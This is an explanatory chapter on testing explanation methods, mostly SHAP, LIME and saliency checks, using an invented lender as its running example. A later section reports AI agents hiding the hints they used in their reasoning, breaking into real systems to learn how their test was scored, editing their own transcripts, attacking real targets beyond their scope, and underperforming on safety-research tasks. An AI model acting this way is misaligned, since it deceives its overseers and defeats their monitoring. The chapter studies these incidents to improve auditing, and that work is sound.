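Measuring how often explanation methods fail requires experiments. Checking a method's explanations is difficult because nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model. Researchers usually work around this by deleting inputs, randomising the model, or planting a rule so that they know what the method should find.

### Deleting inputs

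If an explanation picks out the inputs that mattered most, removing those inputs should change the output more than removing others. In the invented credit case, replacing the missed payment lowers the applicant's risk more than replacing the low income, so an explanation that ranks the missed payment first does better on this test.

A deletion test removes some of the model's input values, but the model needs a value in every field, so the tester has to take replacements from a baseline. Another baseline could reverse the result, so the lender can't use the test to choose a baseline.

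Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with its main words missing. A 2019 benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", deals with this by removing the supposedly important inputs from the data and training a new model. If the new model is nearly as accurate, the inputs can't have mattered much. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random on this benchmark. These poor results are partly due to the new model, which can use substitutes for the removed inputs, such as the debt collector's flag. Our lender couldn't run the test, since it can't retrain a model it bought.

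### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network's answer, depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess on new images. If a map looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the network learned.

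"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps of the pixels that matter to a network's output change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. The tests used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They compared maps using rank correlations between pixels and two measures of visual similarity. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed, and so did GradCAM. The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when the whole network was random. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

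The maps from Integrated Gradients were harder to judge. After several layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, although the correlation between the signed values had fallen to about zero. Anyone who judged the map by eye would probably have accepted it.

Later work has been less critical of Guided BackProp. In a photograph of one bird, a method may outline the bird regardless of what the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

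The check is still an easy way to reject a method, but passing it proves little, because a map can be sensitive to every weight and still highlight the wrong pixels. It is also useful for tabular data. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied SHAP to a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy and to the same classifier trained on random labels. The two sets of explanations were hard to tell apart.

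### Planting a rule

When testers plant a rule, they know what the explanation should contain. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small, hand-built models whose correct attributions follow from the formula and a chosen baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines an input's true importance by altering inputs according to a fixed rule. The correct answer in such tests depends on the chosen definition of importance, so a method designed for another definition may score poorly because it measures something else.

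Planted rules are especially good at exposing particular weaknesses in explanation methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested six models that make decisions from text, keeping only cases where the model had followed the planted rule. Some rules applied whenever any one of several trigger words appeared. The paper measured the share of top-ranked words that were triggers.

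- Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, scored 0.64 to 0.66. If two triggers are present, deleting either leaves the other in place, so neither seems to matter.
- LIME scored 0.49 when there were many triggers.
- Kernel SHAP and a related method, S1-SHAP, scored 0.97 to 0.99, because they also delete words in combination.

This doesn't make SHAP the best method in general. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no attribution method did best in every setting and warned against choosing one by reputation. A vendor could run its own version of the test by training a copy of the credit model on records where every applicant from one made-up branch defaults, checking that the copy has learned the rule, and seeing whether the explanations name the branch.

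### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the numbers alone didn't concern them, since 24 thought the numbers weren't comparable between methods.

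The researchers then measured the disagreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients.

| Data | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 defendants, 7 features | Neural network | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants, 20 features | Neural network and logistic regression | Generally more disagreement than for COMPAS |
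| News sentences | Neural network for text | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words matched in rank |
| Photographs, divided into regions | Image classifier | LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90) |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Image classifier | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost unrelated (0.001) |

Some of the apparent agreement between methods would occur even if they ranked features at random. For COMPAS, one measure counted how many of their top five features two methods shared. With only seven features in total, any two top-five lists share at least three, and random rankings would share 3.6 on average.

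Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, to find out how they choose when explanations conflict. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and Gradient × Input 7%. In 33% of cases they chose a method because of its theory or how recent it was, in 32% because its explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% because LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

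It is risky for an auditor to choose between explanations by intuition, because that means choosing the more plausible one. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone who trusted their intuition about which features should matter could easily have discarded that explanation.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86% who lacked a principled approach therefore represents 12 people, which is suggestive but not a reliable estimate for the profession. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that practitioners working with text valued faithfulness highly, but that inconsistent measures of it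 could deter them from using explanation methods.

### What disagreement tells an auditor

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the invented credit case, the missed payment's Shapley share was 0.137, while removing it alone lowered the risk by 0.18. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a way of altering inputs and a definition of what they are dividing up. An auditor should first check that both methods explain the same output (for instance, the probability of default rather than its log-odds) and group the inputs in the same way. If the methods still disagree once the settings match, or if one gives different answers on repeated runs, one of the methods may be faulty.

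Agreement between explanation methods is some evidence for an explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME and two versions of SHAP on the German Credit data and found similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and the state of the applicant's current account. The paper treats this as a sign that the explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the model's pattern is correct or causal. I would give the two versions of SHAP less weight than two independent methods, because both calculate Shapley values.

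*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the explanations are right. If a vendor has trained its model to produce agreement, an auditor who finds agreement learns mainly that the training worked.

### Small edits and different reasons

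An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) tested this for models that classify text, which a company might use to sort complaints or flag risks. It compared two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa, fairly small models that read a text and assign a label) with four decoders (language models that generate text). The decoders came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

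The experiment used 200 texts per model from each of three collections: short film comments, news items and full film reviews. Each text was altered in 18 ways, using six kinds of edit at three levels of severity, for a total of 64,800 cases across all models. The edits included typos, synonyms, deleted words, shuffled words and translation into German and back. The explanations came from leave-one-out, and a "flip" meant that a different word ranked as most important after the edit.

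| Models | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Encoders, average | 47.0% |
| Decoders, average | 12.5% |
| Llama with 70 billion parameters | 8.3% |

The encoders' labels almost never changed, so a company that monitored only the labels would have noticed nothing. But "small changes" covers very different edits. Deleting words flipped 83% of the encoders' explanations and shuffling them flipped 69%, while synonyms and back-translation flipped only about 3%. (The averages imply roughly 60% for typos.)

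Zhang and colleagues describe a flip as a change in the top word, but their formula compares positions in the text. Suppose the top word in "payment was again late" is "late", in fourth place. If an edit deletes "again", "late" moves to third place and the formula counts a flip, although the top word is the same. If the software follows the formula, some of the flips are false alarms.

The formula could also make a large model look too stable. If a model gives its label a probability so close to 1 that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, all the words tie. Zhang and colleagues break ties by picking the leftmost word, which may well be the same before and after the edit. They found that the gap between encoders and decoders persisted when the label stayed the same, and when they compared the top five words instead of one. Comparing five words makes it less likely that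 shifted positions explain the whole gap, but neither check rules out an effect from ties.

I would therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size. The result also doesn't show that the decoder architecture causes the stability, since even the smallest decoder had over 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* argues that stability depends on the particular combination of model and explanation method. If so, a lender that changes either one has to test again.

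A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A program that gives "income" as the explanation for every applicant is perfectly stable, and in the 2018 tests Guided BackProp's maps stayed the same while the researchers randomized the network's weights. Leave-one-out can repeatedly miss two trigger words when either one is enough to trigger the output. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be "stably misleading". Conversely, if a typo makes a model rely on a different word, a faithful explanation has to change. A company should test stability because unexplained changes are worth investigating, but it needs a separate test of faithfulness.

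### When the explainer and the checker want different things

So far, the people running the tests have wanted to know the answer. Bordt and colleagues point out that a developer fixing a model and a doctor using one usually share that aim with whoever provides the explanation, but a bank and an applicant it refused do not. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

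They argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. But for a complicated model, there is no single true way to divide a decision among its inputs, so many explanations are defensible. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the model and the reference data used as the baseline, so it can choose the explanation that suits it. An outside examiner cannot show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

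The experiments show how much room there is. For one person in an income dataset, four methods gave markedly different charts for the same model. For each applicant in the German Credit data, there were more than 100 counterfactual explanations. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. (Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading.)

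Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model, because the examiner can test the decisions directly. For an auditor looking for discrimination across thousands of cases, this is mostly right, although *XAudit* found that honest explanations can reduce the number of queries. Direct testing doesn't help the applicant, who can't query the model and still needs a letter explaining the decision.

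Even if no unique explanation exists, an examiner who can run the model can still check a counterfactual explanation. The bank's freedom is mostly in choosing which true statements to make, and the replies to Bordt and colleagues try to restrict that choice.

### Fixing the method in advance

One reply is to take the choice of method away from the bank. *Do not explain without context* (2021) says the auditor should specify exactly which data the explanations use, and suggests the training data. A regulator could also fix the method, the settings and the rule for choosing reasons. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) recommends common standards of this kind for fields such as banking.

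Requiring a fixed explanation method would remove much of the bank's discretion, but the bank could still choose its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same method, SHAP, to different types of model that made the same predictions, and the explanations still differed. A fixed method may also work poorly for some models, so the regulator would have to test it on each type of model before requiring it.

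### Having somebody else run it

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that a third party with access to the model could mediate between those giving explanations and those receiving them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), a study of lending, gives the regulator a more active role, choosing a simple explanation of the lender's model and limiting the weights that may appear in it. Focusing the explanation on borrowers over whom the regulator and lender disagree brought the model closer to what the regulator wanted, with less loss of performance than a general-purpose explanation caused. However, the regulator has to know where the two disagree, and a newly appointed auditor may not.

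A cryptographic version lets the bank run the method while keeping its model secret. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank first commits to a model and settings that it can't change later. For each applicant, it runs LIME and produces a proof that it did so correctly with the committed model. The applicant contributes to the random number that determines LIME's samples, so the bank can't keep drawing new samples until it likes the result. For standard LIME on small neural networks, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

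That is fast enough for a refusal letter, though these networks had only two layers of 16 units. The proof shows that the bank ran LIME properly, but it doesn't show that LIME is faithful. Yadav and colleagues also note that the proof offers no protection if the bank trained the model to produce innocuous explanations.

### Registering the procedure

Pre-registration comes from psychology, where researchers could try many analyses and report only the one that worked. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes it as publicly declaring hypotheses, experiments and analysis plans before running anything. A lender could file its explanation method, baseline, random seeds and rule for choosing reasons before it receives its first application.

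The lender could then no longer choose a different procedure for each awkward applicant, but it could still try 20 procedures in private and register the one whose explanations mention age least often. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that pre-registration in science also leaves plenty of room for selective reporting.

Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the stated procedure can confirm only that the procedure could have produced the explanation. The auditor can't tell what else the provider tried. In one of their examples, the first ten explanations looked consistent with the stated procedure, but eight of the first 100 did not. An auditor of a registered procedure should therefore check far more than ten letters, and rerun them with other reasonable baselines and seeds to see which reasons disappear.

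## Explaining language models and AI agents

Suppose the lender uses an AI agent to assess its self-employed applicants. An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. The agent opens an applicant's bank statements, searches them, requests the credit bureau's record and writes notes for itself. After 20 steps, it recommends a refusal, and the applicant asks why.

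A feature attribution divides one number among a fixed set of inputs, and it isn't obvious which number to use for a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next. SHAP could divide up the probability of "irregular" in the sentence "The applicant's income is irregular". But the agent could have written "unsteady" with the same consequences for the applicant, so the shares would partly explain its choice of words. The lender could instead ask why the last word was "refuse" rather than "approve". By then the agent's input includes its own notes, and the biggest share would probably go to the note "income irregular" from step 9. The applicant still wouldn't know why the agent wrote that note, eleven steps before the decision.

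The inputs aren't fixed either. If a tester deletes a line from a bank statement, the agent may run a different search and open documents it didn't open the first time. Many systems also pick at random among the likelier tokens, so the same file can lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. Errors in an explanation also accumulate over a long run. If an explanation is right about each step 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it is right about every step of a 20-step run only 36% of the time.

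Feature shares can still help explain one narrow step, such as the label the agent gives to a single transaction. People explain a whole run using the reasons the model writes down, the computation inside it, or the record of what it did.

### What the model writes about its reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and agents usually write some reasoning before each action. This is the easiest explanation to obtain, and it reads like a colleague's working notes.

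In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such written reasoning on two reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked the models questions, then added a hint to the answer and checked whether a model that used the hint mentioned it. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the test, compares this to passing a student a note before an exam. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. According to The Decoder, they ranged from a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A to a message that the model has unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

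The score is a simple fraction:

disclosure rate = cases where the model used the hint and mentioned it / all cases where the model used the hint

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of them, its rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% and R1 averaged 39%, both higher than comparable models without the reasoning training. Rates varied widely, and the paper reports that they were at least 1% but often below 20%.

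The design is clever because the researchers know that the hint influenced the answer without looking inside the model, but it can't show why the model left the hint out of its written reasoning. Computing's headline, *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose*, goes further than the experiment supports, because a model could also omit the hint if nothing in its training had taught it to report the influence. The test also used questions that the models could answer without writing out their reasoning. When a task is too hard to do without written steps, the text has to contain at least some of the work.

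*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which other researchers cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it. Models could still reach the right answer, so in those cases the written steps can't all have been necessary. The paper also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't reveal how it works inside. They have a point, since a model could write consistent text about a method it never used.

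Auditors can also look for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints to the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) did this with standard questions. One warning sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, the lender could ask the agent whether applicant X's income is steadier than Y's, and then whether Y's is steadier than X's. If the agent answers "yes" both times, with a different argument for each, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Reasoning models generally did better than other models on such checks, but were not entirely faithful.

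### How newer models compare

The 25% and 39% figures describe two models from early 2025 and can't be taken as the rate for models in use at the end of 2026. Repeating the test has also become harder. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, have said that the hint test no longer works because newer models no longer use the hints. If a model uses the hint on only five questions in a thousand, its disclosure rate is calculated from just those five cases.

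*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the earlier tests and cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. One study it discusses found three reasoning models much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but used only one kind of hint on one set of questions. A buyer should therefore be wary of a vendor that gives a single faithfulness score for its model.

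The same review distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly whether a reader of the text could spot the problem they are looking for. The lender's agent might write five true sentences about an applicant's income but omit the fact that mattered most, so the reviewer would miss the reason for the refusal.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the reassurance about hard tasks, since fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning.

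An agent's stated reasoning can suggest what to check, but it is weak evidence that a factor it leaves out played no part. If the agent writes that it skipped the applicant's second bank account because the file was too long, the lender can check the log to see which files the agent opened. If the agent never mentions the applicant's foreign name, the name may still have affected the decision. To find out, the lender would have to change the name, run the file again several times and compare the results.

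### Looking inside the model

Researchers with white-box access can try to study a model without relying on its account of itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so researchers can't understand the model by reading the numbers one by one.

Anthropic's researchers published a way round this in 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. In outline, it works as follows:

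1. Train a second network to imitate part of each layer's work, using only a few active components at a time from a dictionary of millions. The researchers call these components features. (They are patterns inside the model, unlike the features in SHAP, which are its inputs.)
2. Name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for instance.
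3. Put the second network in place of the parts it imitates, run one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
4. Remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram, called an attribution graph.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The fifth step tests whether the graph reflects what the model does, rather than just looking persuasive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model works out the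 state before naming the capital.

The same paper gives an example in which a model's explanation of its reasoning didn't match the computation the researchers found. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the answer and another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. This explanation is plausible, and it probably comes from human explanations of addition in the training data.

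The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this isn't a success rate for language models in general. Even the successful graphs captured only a fraction of what the model did. They leave whatever the dictionary can't reproduce as an unexplained remainder, and the method treats the model's attention to particular earlier words as given rather than explaining it. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours, and an agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens.

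### Narrower questions in 2026

Two leading research teams have since scaled back their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to choosing practical problems and measuring progress on them. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the long-standing goal was to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety straight away or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

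This may be a small loss for auditors, who often have a narrower question, such as whether the model registered something it left out of its written reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool designed for questions like that. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the paragraph has to carry information about the activation.

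The training does not reward the descriptions for being true or even readable, and the two copies could pass information through odd phrases that mean something else to a human reader. The researchers therefore checked the descriptions in other ways, such as testing whether they reveal facts about a user that the model could infer from the conversation. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was in a test but didn't write this down. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The researchers backed up these cases with independent methods, which was wise because the tool's descriptions can contain made-up claims.

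Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The original version averaged data from many positions in the text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the result. Their version mostly discards the noisy positions and more reliably recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary, like one a colleague shares at a lab meeting. An auditor should ask which version of a tool produced a reading, just as they should ask which baseline a SHAP chart uses.

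A lender that rents a language model with black-box access cannot run any of these tools, because they require access to the model's activations, which usually only the developer has.

### Reconstructing motives from logs

A log records what an agent did, but investigators still have to work out why. Investigators had an unusually large amount of material to work with after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other on an unsanctioned message board.

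METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has strong evidence of which agents did what. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though most transcripts had small gaps.

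METR's conclusions about motives are less certain. AI agents read transcripts from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged the reasons each had written down, using as many tags as seemed to apply. They tagged 97 as wanting information about the program that scored the test, or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When each agent was assigned one main motive, about 60% fell under understanding the scorer and about 30% under finding solutions or records. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already written that their task was impossible, so it makes sense that they would look for something other than a genuine solution.

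METR itself gives several reasons for caution:

- The investigators had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.
- The model that did the tagging was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.
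- Results depended on how strictly a search defined its target. One search found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while looser versions put the figure at around 50%.
- Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places. The alterations METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better ones.

The broad finding would hold even if quite a few tags were wrong, because 97 out of 100 leaves plenty of room for error. Wrong tags could much more easily change the split between 60% and 30%, so an argument shouldn't rely heavily on it.

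METR also could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This ruled out the most direct test of a motive, changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) complains that the investigators had little more than the system's description of itself, and that nobody appears to have examined the model's internals. The criticism is fair, although Henry accepts that existing tools work poorly on long runs by agents.

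### When investigators can rerun the model

Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July 2026 the company reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

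The investigators had by then used four methods, and the fullest results are for Claude Mythos 5.

| Method | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model described 72% of its results as simulated and clearly recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet | Models don't write down everything |
| Stopping the run to ask questions | It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% if told that the answer was a private note | The wording of a question changes the answer |
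| Editing the transcript and rerunning | At one point, signs of a real system raised written doubts from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time | Edits can't recreate the original conditions perfectly |
| Internal analysis | In 44 of 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, a tool picked up a signal that they were real | The tool can invent things |

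The investigators also showed fresh copies of the model each result by itself and asked whether it came from a real system, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be real. Comparing this with the 1% is slightly unfair, because the copies had to answer the question while the original model only commented when it happened to. Still, the original called most of the same results simulated, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, and something in the long series of earlier steps led it to the wrong conclusion.

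Rerunning the model gave the most informative evidence. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have reduced the harmful actions, but it mostly didn't. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route. The investigators also tried inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last item in its context, but only 40% of the time when three more of its own turns had followed. This suggests that the model continued partly because it had already started, a more mundane explanation than the one it wrote down.

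A different Claude model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the investigators restarted it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original log is accurate, but it doesn't show how rarely the model stops there, and anyone reading it would conclude that evidence of real harm made the model stop. An applicant who wants to know why the agent refused them has the same problem, because the agent might have approved them if it had processed their file again.

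Anthropic describes the results from inside the models as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. For example, its tool described some of Mythos 5's answers as building a justification for continuing. The model may have been rationalising, or the tool may have just been describing the text, which was an argument for continuing.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That reason is understandable, but both methods rely on the model's own account, which misled the company in July. The rerun experiments deserve at least as much weight, because the investigators changed one thing and measured the effect.

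Monitors, like people, can be misled by a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads chains of thought after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But Henry quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Both can be true because reading an agent's reasoning works well when the agent writes openly about what it is doing, but badly when it has a convincing story.

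Explaining how a model came to behave this way is harder still. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause, though it has some evidence that more alignment training reduces the problem. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work when a task was framed as safety research, but it did not find the exact cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data and rerun the models, as well as read the logs.

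### What financial firms propose

The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings banks, insurers and technology companies together with regulators, and one of its workshops is on explaining generative AI. The minutes report members' views anonymously. These views are not official policy, but they are useful evidence of how firms think about the problem.

According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, one member suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help firms assess how decisions have evolved during a system's development. That is sensible for developers, who can tolerate some false leads, but sending the same text to a customer as the reason for a refusal would be risky. Another member asked for a clear distinction between global and local explanations.

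Members also questioned how long keeping a human in the loop would remain practical. One thought that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor individual components in real time, as well as outputs. At the lender, a reviewer who sees only the word "refuse" and a tidy paragraph can't tell that the agent looked at just one of the applicant's two bank accounts.

By June the workshop had settled on a definition based on outcomes, which the Bank of England's minutes for that month describe as focusing on understanding decision-making and whether systems behave as intended. The group's case study uses human review, adversarial testing and documentation that an auditor can check. Most of this is evidence that a firm has the system under control, which helps managers and supervisors more than it helps a refused applicant.

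The workshop's case for explaining the whole system is more convincing. Most uses of generative AI combine several models and other components, and suppliers can update each one independently. Firms therefore need to know how the parts interact, and to test them separately and together. Members of another workshop had complained in February that vendors change their products at short notice, which could make a firm's tests out of date.

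Members also complained that outside suppliers disclose too little, and one suggested separate playbooks for companies that develop models and those that use them. That seems right, because the two can gather different evidence. A developer can examine activations and search training data. The lender can't, but it can save every document the agent opened and a record of every action it took, where the agent can't alter them. It can also rerun a disputed file many times with one fact changed, if its contract requires the vendor to keep the old model available.

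## Experiments with the people who read explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to the person reading it. The lender's reviewer is supposed to notice when a score is wrong, and the applicant needs to know whether a refusal is worth contesting. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to some people, giving others a different explanation or none, and comparing what the groups do. Much of this work is about over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

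### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some participants also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

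People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The difference in the first experiment was about 0.9 standard deviations, converted from the reported test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

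The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about a third of a standard deviation in a repeat with prices closer to the American average.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who got no warning did worse again if they saw the formula, but for those who got the warning, the formula made no significant difference. The researchers think the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

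The lender could easily adopt both remedies by asking the reviewer for an opinion before showing him the score and by flagging unusual files. The remedies would still need testing there, since these experiments used laypeople and one simple pricing model.

### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

Technical training doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

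The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. One of the others wrote that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income, and that this "makes sense". Only one person noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names.

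On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. This shows that a validator can have a popular tool, a tutorial and high confidence, and still miss a serious fault. The study can't show whether the tools helped or hurt, because nobody did the task without one.

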